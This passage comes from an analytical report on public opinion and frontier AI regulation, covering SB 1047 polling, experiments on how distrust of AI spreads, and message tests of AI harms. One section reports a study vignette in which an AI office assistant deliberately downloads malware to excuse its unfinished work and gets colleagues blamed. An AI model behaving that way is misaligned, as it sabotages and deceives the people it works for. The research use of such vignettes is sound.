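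The description was misleading about who would pay fines. The bill's cost thresholds were far above what most start-ups spend on training, so an ordinary small start-up would not have been fined. The description was more accurate about the agency. Until an amendment on 15 August, the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance, although overseeing compliance is a narrower job than deciding how companies may develop AI.

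Mentioning a regulator probably lowered support, but not by enough to explain the Chamber's result. When AIPI asked about individual provisions in July, 53% supported the new division and 74% supported safety measures on advanced models. The jointly written September poll mentioned both a new state regulator and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and still found 62% support. The mention of start-up fines and the omission of the bill's purpose are more likely causes of the Chamber's result.

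Binder's and YouGov's questions had the opposite fault. They described tests for dangers such as attacks on the power grid, followed by "reasonable safeguards" if the tests found any, and included no costs or objections. Support was almost identical, at 77% of likely voters in California in May and 78% of registered voters across the country in September. Such similar results from two very different electorates, asked nearly the same question, are further evidence that the wording affected the answers.

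None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording, because the polls also differed in their samples, in the questions that came first, and in whether the middle option was "not sure" or "neutral". To isolate it, a pollster would have to randomly assign people in the same survey to read either the AIPI or the Chamber description.

### The jointly written poll

After critics objected to the earlier polls, AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, worked out new questions and wording with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account of the campaign, calls this an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposing sides design together.

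Their first question listed the main duties on developers: safety protocols, audits and certifying compliance. Respondents then read opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, followed by supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Net support was 37 points, close to the 39 points AIPI found in July. This is good evidence that AIPI did not get its majority by being unfair to the bill's opponents.

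Respondents then said which side they agreed with more, first after a fuller set of arguments and again after a list of well-known supporters and critics.

| What respondents considered | For the bill | Against | Net | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its provisions and a short case from each side | 62% | 25% | +37 | 68% | 53% |
| Fuller arguments | 54% | 28% | +26 | 61% | 46% |
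| Well-known supporters and critics, with their arguments | 48% | 33% | +15 | 50% | 47% |

More respondents supported the bill than opposed it in every question, but its lead fell by more than half. Between the first question and the last, support dropped 18 points among Democrats and six among Republicans. The critics listed in the last question included two prominent Democrats, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the supporters included Elon Musk. Some Democrats may have followed their party's politicians. But the last question also added new arguments, such as the bill's vague language and its effect on start-ups, so the names may not account for the whole drop.

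In a real campaign, voters would have heard both the arguments and the names. The 48% to 33% result may therefore be a better guide to how the bill would have fared after months of advertising than the 62% result.

### The dispute over sponsored polls

Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the Chamber's question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. Strictly speaking, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was badly biased and that it was surprising only 46% opposed the bill in response. The strategist considered AIPI's wording much fairer but acknowledged that people could dispute its choice of arguments. The Chamber replied that its question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the text on financial penalties.

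That reply does not explain why the question left out what developers would be penalised for. Rosenblatt also writes in the memo that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the memo's five questions measured that concern. The question about the bill presented job losses as something "some say" would happen, then asked respondents to judge the bill.

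Opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased too, since groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. They had some reason to be suspicious, because AIPI says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" and uses polls to press lawmakers for action. Its July description of the bill also made it hard to reject, because few people would defend a company that causes a catastrophe after neglecting precautions.

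*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes this kind of objection to a later AI survey by Blue Rose Research. One of the survey's questions set protecting workers against letting technology companies profit. ITIF argues that most people will naturally choose the workers, and that their choice is no evidence of the AI policy they want. This goes too far, because the answers do show which consideration people put first when they have to choose between the two. But they don't show whether people would accept the drawbacks of a particular law, and neither do the answers to the Binder and Chamber polls.

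The university survey is the best evidence against the charge that sponsorship biased the polls, because no advocacy group paid for it. It found 56.9% for the bill and 14.7% against, a lead of 42 points. That lead was larger than in the joint poll and smaller than in YouGov's. USC released the survey on 30 September, the day after Newsom's veto, so its publication could not have influenced his decision.

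### What an opinion on an unfamiliar bill measures

Few voters would have read SB 1047 or followed its amendments. Many people polled on such a bill probably form an opinion on the spot, based on the description and whatever general attitudes it brings to mind.

AIPI's July results show signs of this. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% thought their state representatives should vote for it, and 38% were not sure. So at least a fifth of supporters did not say their representatives should vote for the bill. Yet almost everyone answered when asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and the results show no "not sure" group for that question. At least 37% of the sample must have judged how strict the bill was while being unsure how their representatives should vote.

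In August, AIPI asked whether companies should be able to redact parts of their published safety protocols. Three-quarters of respondents took a side, with 51% against redaction and 25% for it, though probably few of them had a view on this before the survey.

Answers formed this way still suggest that most Californians liked the idea of making AI developers test for catastrophic dangers, and that many disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining start-ups. A legislator could learn from them how each side's campaign might work, but not how many constituents had already made up their minds.

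Questions about voting are even more sensitive to wording. In AIPI's July poll, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported SB 1047, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. Among Latino respondents, 38% also said more likely. In September, the Latino Community Foundation (2024) polled 902 Latino voters in California, and eight in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The question named no bill and described an aim few people would object to. The same voters overwhelmingly listed the cost of living, housing and jobs as the country's top issues.

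Answers about state versus federal law also depend on the wording. The Chamber found that voters preferred to address safe AI development at the federal level, by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. A voter could, without contradiction, prefer federal action and still want California to lead if Congress did not act.

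Some researchers try to get past first reactions by informing people before asking their views. The Program for Public Consultation's (2025) questionnaire explains problems with AI before asking about policy. A briefing can also influence answers, and this one begins with everyday failures such as incorrect information and biased decisions. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared their views with those of control groups. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, which is not a frontier AI law.

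### Did distrust produce the support?

Binder's survey included questions about both distrust and the bill. In it, 66% of likely voters did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety when developing AI, 25% did, and 10% were unsure. The memo breaks down support for the bill by party and race, but not by distrust. AIPI's questionnaire had no question about trust, and its published tables for July break down results only by age, sex, race, education, party and employment in the technology industry.

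Binder's totals are consistent with distrustful voters supporting the bill much more than other voters, somewhat less, or at the same rate. If all the distrustful voters supported it, about 32% of the others did. If all the others supported it, about 65% of the distrustful voters did.

The bill's backers still linked the two findings. In Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Teri Olle, who directed the group's California branch, said the polling showed that the public "doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". Neither of the two YouGov questions the group published mentions trust.

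The Latino Community Foundation's poll gives a slightly better indication, because it included a question about a specific everyday fear, job loss. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reports that 44% of respondents called AI a bad idea that would cost jobs, while 56% saw it as "just a new tool". Economic Security Project Action reports that 75% of the foundation's respondents supported SB 1047. Even if everyone in the first group supported the bill, at least 55% of the second group must have supported it.

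General dislike of AI was not the main source of support either. Only 26% of respondents to the Chamber's survey said they had a negative view of AI when asked before receiving any information. The universities' survey found 56.9% support for the bill among the same kind of voters, which implies that more than half of its supporters did not have a negative view of AI. This is approximate because it combines two surveys a month apart. People with a neutral view of AI could also still distrust the companies.

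AIPI also asked which side's arguments people found more convincing. In July, 57% sided with the supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 16% with the opponents' arguments about innovation, red tape and fear-mongering. In August the figures were 70% and 16%. Most respondents were therefore persuaded by the case for preventing catastrophe when the opposing case was mainly about protecting business.

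Support for the bill was lower in the joint poll, where opponents argued that it could concentrate power in the AI industry, that AI laws should deal with current harms, and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. In that poll, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. The second argument is an argument for crowding out, because it puts everyday problems ahead of catastrophic ones. But respondents judged the three arguments together, so the poll cannot show how many of the 28% were persuaded by the second argument.

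Another question in the joint poll compared fear of misuse with distrust of large companies more directly. Asked which worried them more, 54% of respondents chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% chose the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed-source AI. In this question, distrust of large companies was a reason to oppose SB 1047, because opponents said the bill would strengthen the largest ones. Someone who disliked Google could oppose the bill for that reason, or support it because they did not trust Google to test its own models. None of the published questions compared a warning about biological weapons with a warning about careless companies as reasons to support the bill, so the polls don't show which would have won more support.

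## Experiments: does one worry about AI spread or crowd out another?

The polls on SB 1047 could not show whether distrust of AI led people to support the bill. Randomised experiments can test for such an effect, and researchers have used them to test several of the steps between an everyday complaint about AI and a view about AI law, but not the whole sequence.

### From one faulty algorithm to the next

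In 2016 an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care for disabled residents cut one woman's help from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, told 205 people her story. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

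People who read about the algorithm expected more mistakes in Kentucky. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalize more readily from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans before collecting data. The table gives average ratings from six of their comparisons.

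| Job that went wrong | Participants | Expected errors by another algorithm | Expected errors by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud checks | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate given | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
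| Unemployment benefits, with states' algorithms described as dissimilar | 403, including comparison groups | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, with a person checking the next algorithm | 304, including a comparison group | 4.30 | 4.60 |

The gap in the first three rows is about a third of a standard deviation, so roughly 64% of people who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than the average person in the other group.

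The main reason seems to be that people think algorithms are much the same. Participants rated how similar algorithms doing this kind of work are at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for people doing it. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question quiz about AI made no difference to the effect. But the gap almost disappeared when participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision.

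In the benefits experiment, a message distinguishing one kind of AI from others stopped distrust from spreading between them. This could be a problem for anyone hoping that everyday distrust will help a frontier bill, because such a bill depends on the same distinction. A sponsor who assures start-ups that SB 1047 covers only models costing over $100 million to train is also telling voters that the dangerous systems are unlike the ones they know.

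In these studies, distrust only had to spread from one algorithm to another that did the same clerical job. No group in these comparisons read about a job done well, so part of the gap may reflect what people already thought of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues reduced this problem in some studies by telling all participants that, on average, 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong.

A failure at a simple task can also make AI look weak. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy, because they assumed that what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. Software that gets a sum wrong could therefore make frontier AI look less dangerous, in which case algorithmic transference would reduce support for regulating it.

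Distrust may also lead people to avoid AI instead of seeking laws about it. Longoni and colleagues had 201 parents and expectant mothers read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then asked whether they would apply for cash assistance if they needed it. Those who read about the algorithm were less willing to apply, averaging 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, compared with 2.93 for those who read about the person.

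Longoni and colleagues warn that faulty AI may undermine the government bodies that use it. This could reduce support for regulation, because Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were also more willing to slow or ban advanced AI. For example, a scandal over a benefits algorithm might lower trust in both AI and the government that would have to regulate it.

Transference was also stronger among people who already felt uncomfortable with new technology. In a study of 400 people, the effect was clear only in those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort, slightly below the average of 3.41. If those people already support AI rules, bad news about an algorithm may strengthen their views without adding many supporters.

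### When an AI does wrong on purpose

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied what happens when an AI deliberately does something wrong, rather than making a mistake such as miscalculating a benefit. Deliberate wrongdoing is closer to the fears behind frontier regulation.

In their first study, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, which was a chatbot in some versions and a human in others. In the immoral version, the assistant downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its unfinished work. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and many of them got into trouble for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant followed the normal procedure to download software it needed.

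Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do wrong and to do good, and how much it deserved moral concern. They gave the same ratings for assistants of that kind in general. One wrongdoing item concerned doing something illegal against the orders of an authority figure, which resembles a small-scale loss of control.

The second study had 684 participants and asked about broader groups. Participants rated "AIs, in general", "humans, in general" and the assistant, which was now named Ezal. People in a pilot study had found the name neither very human nor very machine-like. The table shows how much wrongdoing participants expected from each.

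| Who participants rated | After the neutral act | After the immoral act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
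| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, one bad assistant damaged its group's reputation whether it was a chatbot or a human, and the difference in damage could be due to chance. In the second study, distrust spread from one AI to all AIs, but not from one human to all humans. The increase of 1.10 points for AIs in general is about 0.8 standard deviations, judging by the published standard errors. Psychologists would normally call that a large effect.

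The double standard applies only to how much one act changed people's opinions. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15).

Distrust appears to weaken as it spreads to less similar systems. In one study, distrust of chatbot assistants in general rose 63% as much as distrust of the chatbot itself. In another, distrust of all AIs rose 39% as much as distrust of Ezal. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, the effect could be weaker still for a model that people have never used and that might be dangerous for quite different reasons.

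People also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern after Ezal's sabotage, with the average falling from 4.28 to 3.65. Manoli and colleagues also report a significant fall in how likely people thought AIs were to do good, but the average only fell from 4.95 to 4.73, and their standard errors suggest that a difference this small could be due to chance.

Participants answered immediately after reading the story, so the effect may not last. None of the questions were about law. Everyday pessimism about AI hardly changed in Quinnipiac's polls after the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a real and much more serious case of AI misconduct. Quinnipiac's question differed from those of Manoli and colleagues, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large experimental effect will appear in national opinion.

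### News about jobs

One experiment connects an everyday worry with support for regulation. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told people how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work that depends on thinking, and compared them with a placebo group. They expected this information to make people favour regulation, especially if it concerned their own type of job.

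On average the news had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. This is the best experimental evidence that an everyday fear can increase demand for AI regulation, though mainly among people who already know something about technology.

Knowledge made no difference to algorithmic transference, in contrast to Heinrich and Witko's result. Perhaps people need some knowledge to see how a story about software affects their own jobs and what a law could do about it, but not to conclude that a second algorithm will fail like the first. Heinrich and Witko's main predictions were about people in general, so another experiment should confirm the result for knowledgeable people before anyone relies on it. The result also concerns AI regulation in general and may not extend to laws on frontier AI.

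Other experiments give mixed results on whether news or experience of technology changes what people want from government:

- Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention.
- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.
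- Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. They came to like the technology more and felt no more at risk from it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

The British result fits poorly with a simple account of spillover, because demand for government help rose while opinions of the technology improved. A campaign that made people dislike AI more would not necessarily make them want more regulation, and people who like AI may still want protection from its effects.

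News of layoffs could matter more than news about technology itself. *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, by Heinrich, Archer and Witko, describes two experiments in Britain and the United States. The experiments test whether stories about layoffs at well-known firms worsen people's general feelings about AI, and whether those feelings then affect their views on policy.

### A bad experience with an algorithmic boss

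Most of these experiments use stories, but everyday distrust often comes from personal experience. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 American workers such an experience in an experiment summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*.

The workers thought they were applying for one of two short jobs, one paying $3 and the other $1. Either an algorithm or a member of staff told them which job they would get, so some workers believed that an algorithm had judged them unsuitable for the better-paid job. In fact, everyone did the same work. Several days later, a different employer asked whether they supported using algorithms instead of officials to make public decisions, such as who gets parole or food stamps.

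Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put less effort into the job, but their views on government use of AI did not change, even if the algorithm had turned them down for the better job.

Reading about AI did change their views. As part of the job, some workers rated expert comments about the benefits or dangers of AI, while others rated comments about fashion. Days later, those who read about benefits were more supportive of government algorithms. This effect was at least four times as large as the largest estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss. Those who read about dangers were eight percentage points less likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to enforce building rules.

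News coverage of AI failures may therefore affect public opinion more than the failures people experience themselves. A worker turned down by an algorithm may see the rejection as one company's bad decision until a journalist or politician presents it as part of a wider problem. But losing the chance to earn an extra $2 is a small grievance, and losing a career or a home might have a stronger effect. The final survey also asked about the government's use of AI, which differs from controlling the companies that develop it.

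### The distraction argument

Whether one worry about AI crowds out another became a public controversy in 2023, after prominent scientists and company leaders warned that AI might cause human extinction. Critics replied that these warnings distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, disinformation and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this criticism, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics added that talk of distant dangers suited technology companies because it drew attention away from what their products were doing now.

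The critics worried about politicians as well as the public. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A Lords committee still considered catastrophic risks possible but less likely.

Some people who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that argument over smaller problems has derailed discussion of the largest one. This complaint matters more for frontier AI regulation. Either complaint could be wrong, because people can pay more attention to AI and less to other subjects, and a person who learns of one danger from AI may become more alert to others.

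### What the catastrophe headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three preregistered experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw five about AI's present harms or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

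Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who saw catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi corrected their significance tests because some of their 69 registered hypotheses would look true by chance.

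| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
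| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result.

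The June results also count against a large effect. Working back from the published significance levels puts any fall in the rated likelihood or seriousness of present harms at about 0.2 points at most. A small reduction is therefore possible, but reading five headlines about catastrophe did not make people stop worrying about bias or job losses.

Worry about catastrophe may also spread a little to everyday worries, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence that it displaces them. In February the catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, and they raised its perceived capability for present harms by about two-thirds as much. In June the effect on present harms was about half as large as the effect on catastrophe, measured on the same scale, but it was no longer significant after correction.

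### Do present harms distract from catastrophe?

The experiments could also test the reverse effect, because people who read about present harms rated catastrophic outcomes too. Hoes and Gilardi plot those ratings in a figure, but the article's text includes no estimate of how the present-harm headlines changed them. Across all groups combined, participants rated AI as less capable of causing catastrophe than present harms, and rated catastrophe as less likely. These combined ratings cannot show whether reading about job losses or deepfakes made people more or less concerned about catastrophe.

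The effect may not be the same in both directions. A story about AI ending humanity implies that AI is powerful enough to take someone's job too, while a story about a biased hiring tool implies much less about what AI can do. Hoes and Gilardi also used factor analysis to see which answers go together, and found that people treat catastrophic and immediate risks as distinct. The two worries may still be related, but it isn't safe to use either as a measure of the other.

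Hoes and Gilardi have made their data and code public, so other researchers can estimate the missing effect. They also recorded how participants ranked different outcomes, whether they signed a petition for responsible AI development, and, in May, whether they supported AI governance and policies. The article's main results do not cover these measures. The rankings would be especially useful for testing crowding out.

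Even a clear answer would apply only to brief exposure, because participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas a news story about data centres or chatbots can run for months. The control group read nothing, so some effects could come from thinking about AI at all rather than from the headlines' content. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but it leaves open what happens when someone has to choose between the two.

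Legislators and editors often do have to choose, and the experiments did not measure how they divide their time and space.

### Attention outside the laboratory

Records from 2023 give a rough picture of public and political attention, and most of them do not support the distraction argument. In October, several months after the extinction warnings, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled.

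The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is evidence that one worry about AI can crowd out another. Three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and domestic bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright all increased after the warnings. General interest in AI was also growing, so these increases alone prove little. After adjustment for that interest, a one standard deviation increase in searches about extinction risk was associated with a decrease of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches about AI ethics. Most of the other estimates could not be distinguished from zero. The adjustment does not account for other events that affected both kinds of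 search, so even the decrease for copyright may not mean that extinction risk drew attention away from it.

Crowding out can also happen while discussion of every concern is growing. If total discussion of AI doubled while discussion of bias grew by half, bias would receive more attention than before, but its share of the total would fall by a quarter. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong about public opinion and about the groups that campaign on AI policy.

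These checks, like the headline experiments, mostly measure how extinction warnings affected other concerns. The search data provide only a little evidence about whether everyday concerns reduced worry about extinction, and it is ambiguous. Searches about extinction risk fell after peaking in spring 2023, while searches about several everyday problems kept rising. Everyday problems might have displaced the fear of extinction, but the same pattern would appear if a burst of news about extinction had ended.

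### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests whether a bad everyday experience with AI makes someone more likely to support a specific frontier law. Longoni and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues studied how distrust spreads from one AI to others but did not ask about law. Heinrich and Witko asked about regulation, but of AI in general. Margalit and Raviv gave people a real experience and then asked about government algorithms. Combining these results would not answer the question, because distrust could fade at any step or change from a belief that AI is dangerous to a belief that it doesn't work. Tests of which messages lead people to act usually begin with a campaigner's argument rather than a bad experience.

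The missing experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of people would support a frontier bill anyway, and a bad experience with AI raised this to 65%. Researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longoni and colleagues usually aimed for 100 per group, which was enough for their purpose but would probably miss an effect of this size. Testing whether the effect depends on how similar frontier models sound to everyday AI would take even more people.

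The experiment would also have to use a bill that does not solve the problem participants read about. If people who have just read about a wrongly rejected insurance claim become more supportive of "AI regulation", they may only want insurers to review claims properly.

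## Message tests: which AI harms move people to act?

Campaigners want to know which AI danger to talk about to get people to sign a petition, write to a legislator or march. Human extinction ranked last in two message tests, one American and one British. The tests are good evidence that everyday harms motivate more people than extinction does, but much weaker evidence that those people will go on to support frontier AI regulation.

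### The American test

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the warnings about AI that would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

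Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. Unlike a rating scale, it forces people to choose between messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling. In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

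| Message about | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Every "most" comes with a "least", so the scores add up to zero and some message has to score badly, however persuasive they all are. The table would look the same whether all 100 people or none of them were ready to sign a petition after reading any of the four messages.

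In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Messages about weapons finished in the top half, which complicates the usual summary of this result, that catastrophe doesn't motivate people. They did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons were among the harms SB 1047 aimed to prevent, so a campaign for a frontier bill could talk about catastrophic risk without mentioning extinction, and might reach some conservatives that way. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions at the time raised the scores for weapons.

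### How far to trust the ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Their paper is a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They think extinction risk is real and want policies that reduce it, but they had a strategy to argue for, and they tested it with their own messages.

With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can greatly lower a theme's average score. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did very poorly. Without it, the theme's average score was zero. Better writing might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above the score for jobs.

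The paper offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

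People can pick a message as compelling without acting on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may therefore prompt less action than the score suggests.

Average scores can also hide a committed minority. In the invented example, ten people found the extinction message the most compelling. If those ten wrote letters and the 45 who chose jobs did nothing, the extinction message would have been the most useful despite scoring lowest.

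### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial in March 2026 that measured action more directly. According to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, researchers would divide a representative sample into groups, have the groups read about different AI harms, and then measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. The organisation proposed eight versions of the experiment and promised results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

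*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports the results of a trial that randomised 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plans in advance and combined measures of willingness to act into an index.

| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

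The essay deserves some caution because it repeats the unsupported claim that concern about losing control of AI has halved, and it misdescribes one of the three psychological barriers in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the strongest harm. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The real differences could be small. Suppose people who read about no harm averaged 3.00 on a seven-point scale of willingness to act, and people who read about environmental harm averaged 3.50. If those averages were 0 and 100 on the index, job loss would correspond to 3.29 and extinction to 3.07.

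People who felt angry, thought the harm was happening now, or were concerned for other people were more likely to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the researchers randomised what people read, not how angry they felt, so people who were already politically active may have been angrier.

The two tests had similar results for extinction but for little else. Jobs came first in America but well behind environmental harm in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, and the British relationships theme was not specifically about children. Existing concern about the climate may also have helped the environmental message. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), an estimated 58% of British adults named climate change among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and only 9% named AI. A message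 linking AI to environmental damage reaches many people who already worry about the environment, while a message about AI and extinction has to introduce most people to the idea.

Other British research ranks the harms differently. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried both politicians and the public more than jobs did. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes Social Change Lab's own research, in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to cause protest. The index points to environmental harm instead. Both findings could be correct, because people may not think they can do anything about the harm that worries them most.

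### What did people sign?

More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, and the trial comes closer than the earlier experiments to linking an everyday harm with political action. But the essay gives only the overall share of signers, so it doesn't show whether people who read about environmental harm signed more often than people who read about extinction.

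Even the figures for each group might not settle the matter. If the trial had eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, two groups would have to differ by roughly six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The essay describes the petition only as one "for AI regulation", which could cover very different demands. For comparison, Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), a later petition to the British prime minister, calls for bans on software that supposedly predicts crime and on AI that makes decisions about asylum or welfare. Those bans would not require any developer to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

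If the trial's petition did not include duties on frontier developers, the signatures are evidence that people who have read about an AI harm will support some kind of AI regulation, but not that their support extends to frontier AI regulation.

### From everyday harms to frontier rules

The strategic argument built on these tests is that politicians have little reason to defy the technology industry over AI when few voters care about the issue. On this view, campaigners should start with harms that make people angry, use that anger to push AI up the political agenda, and then ask for laws broad enough to reduce catastrophic risk as well.

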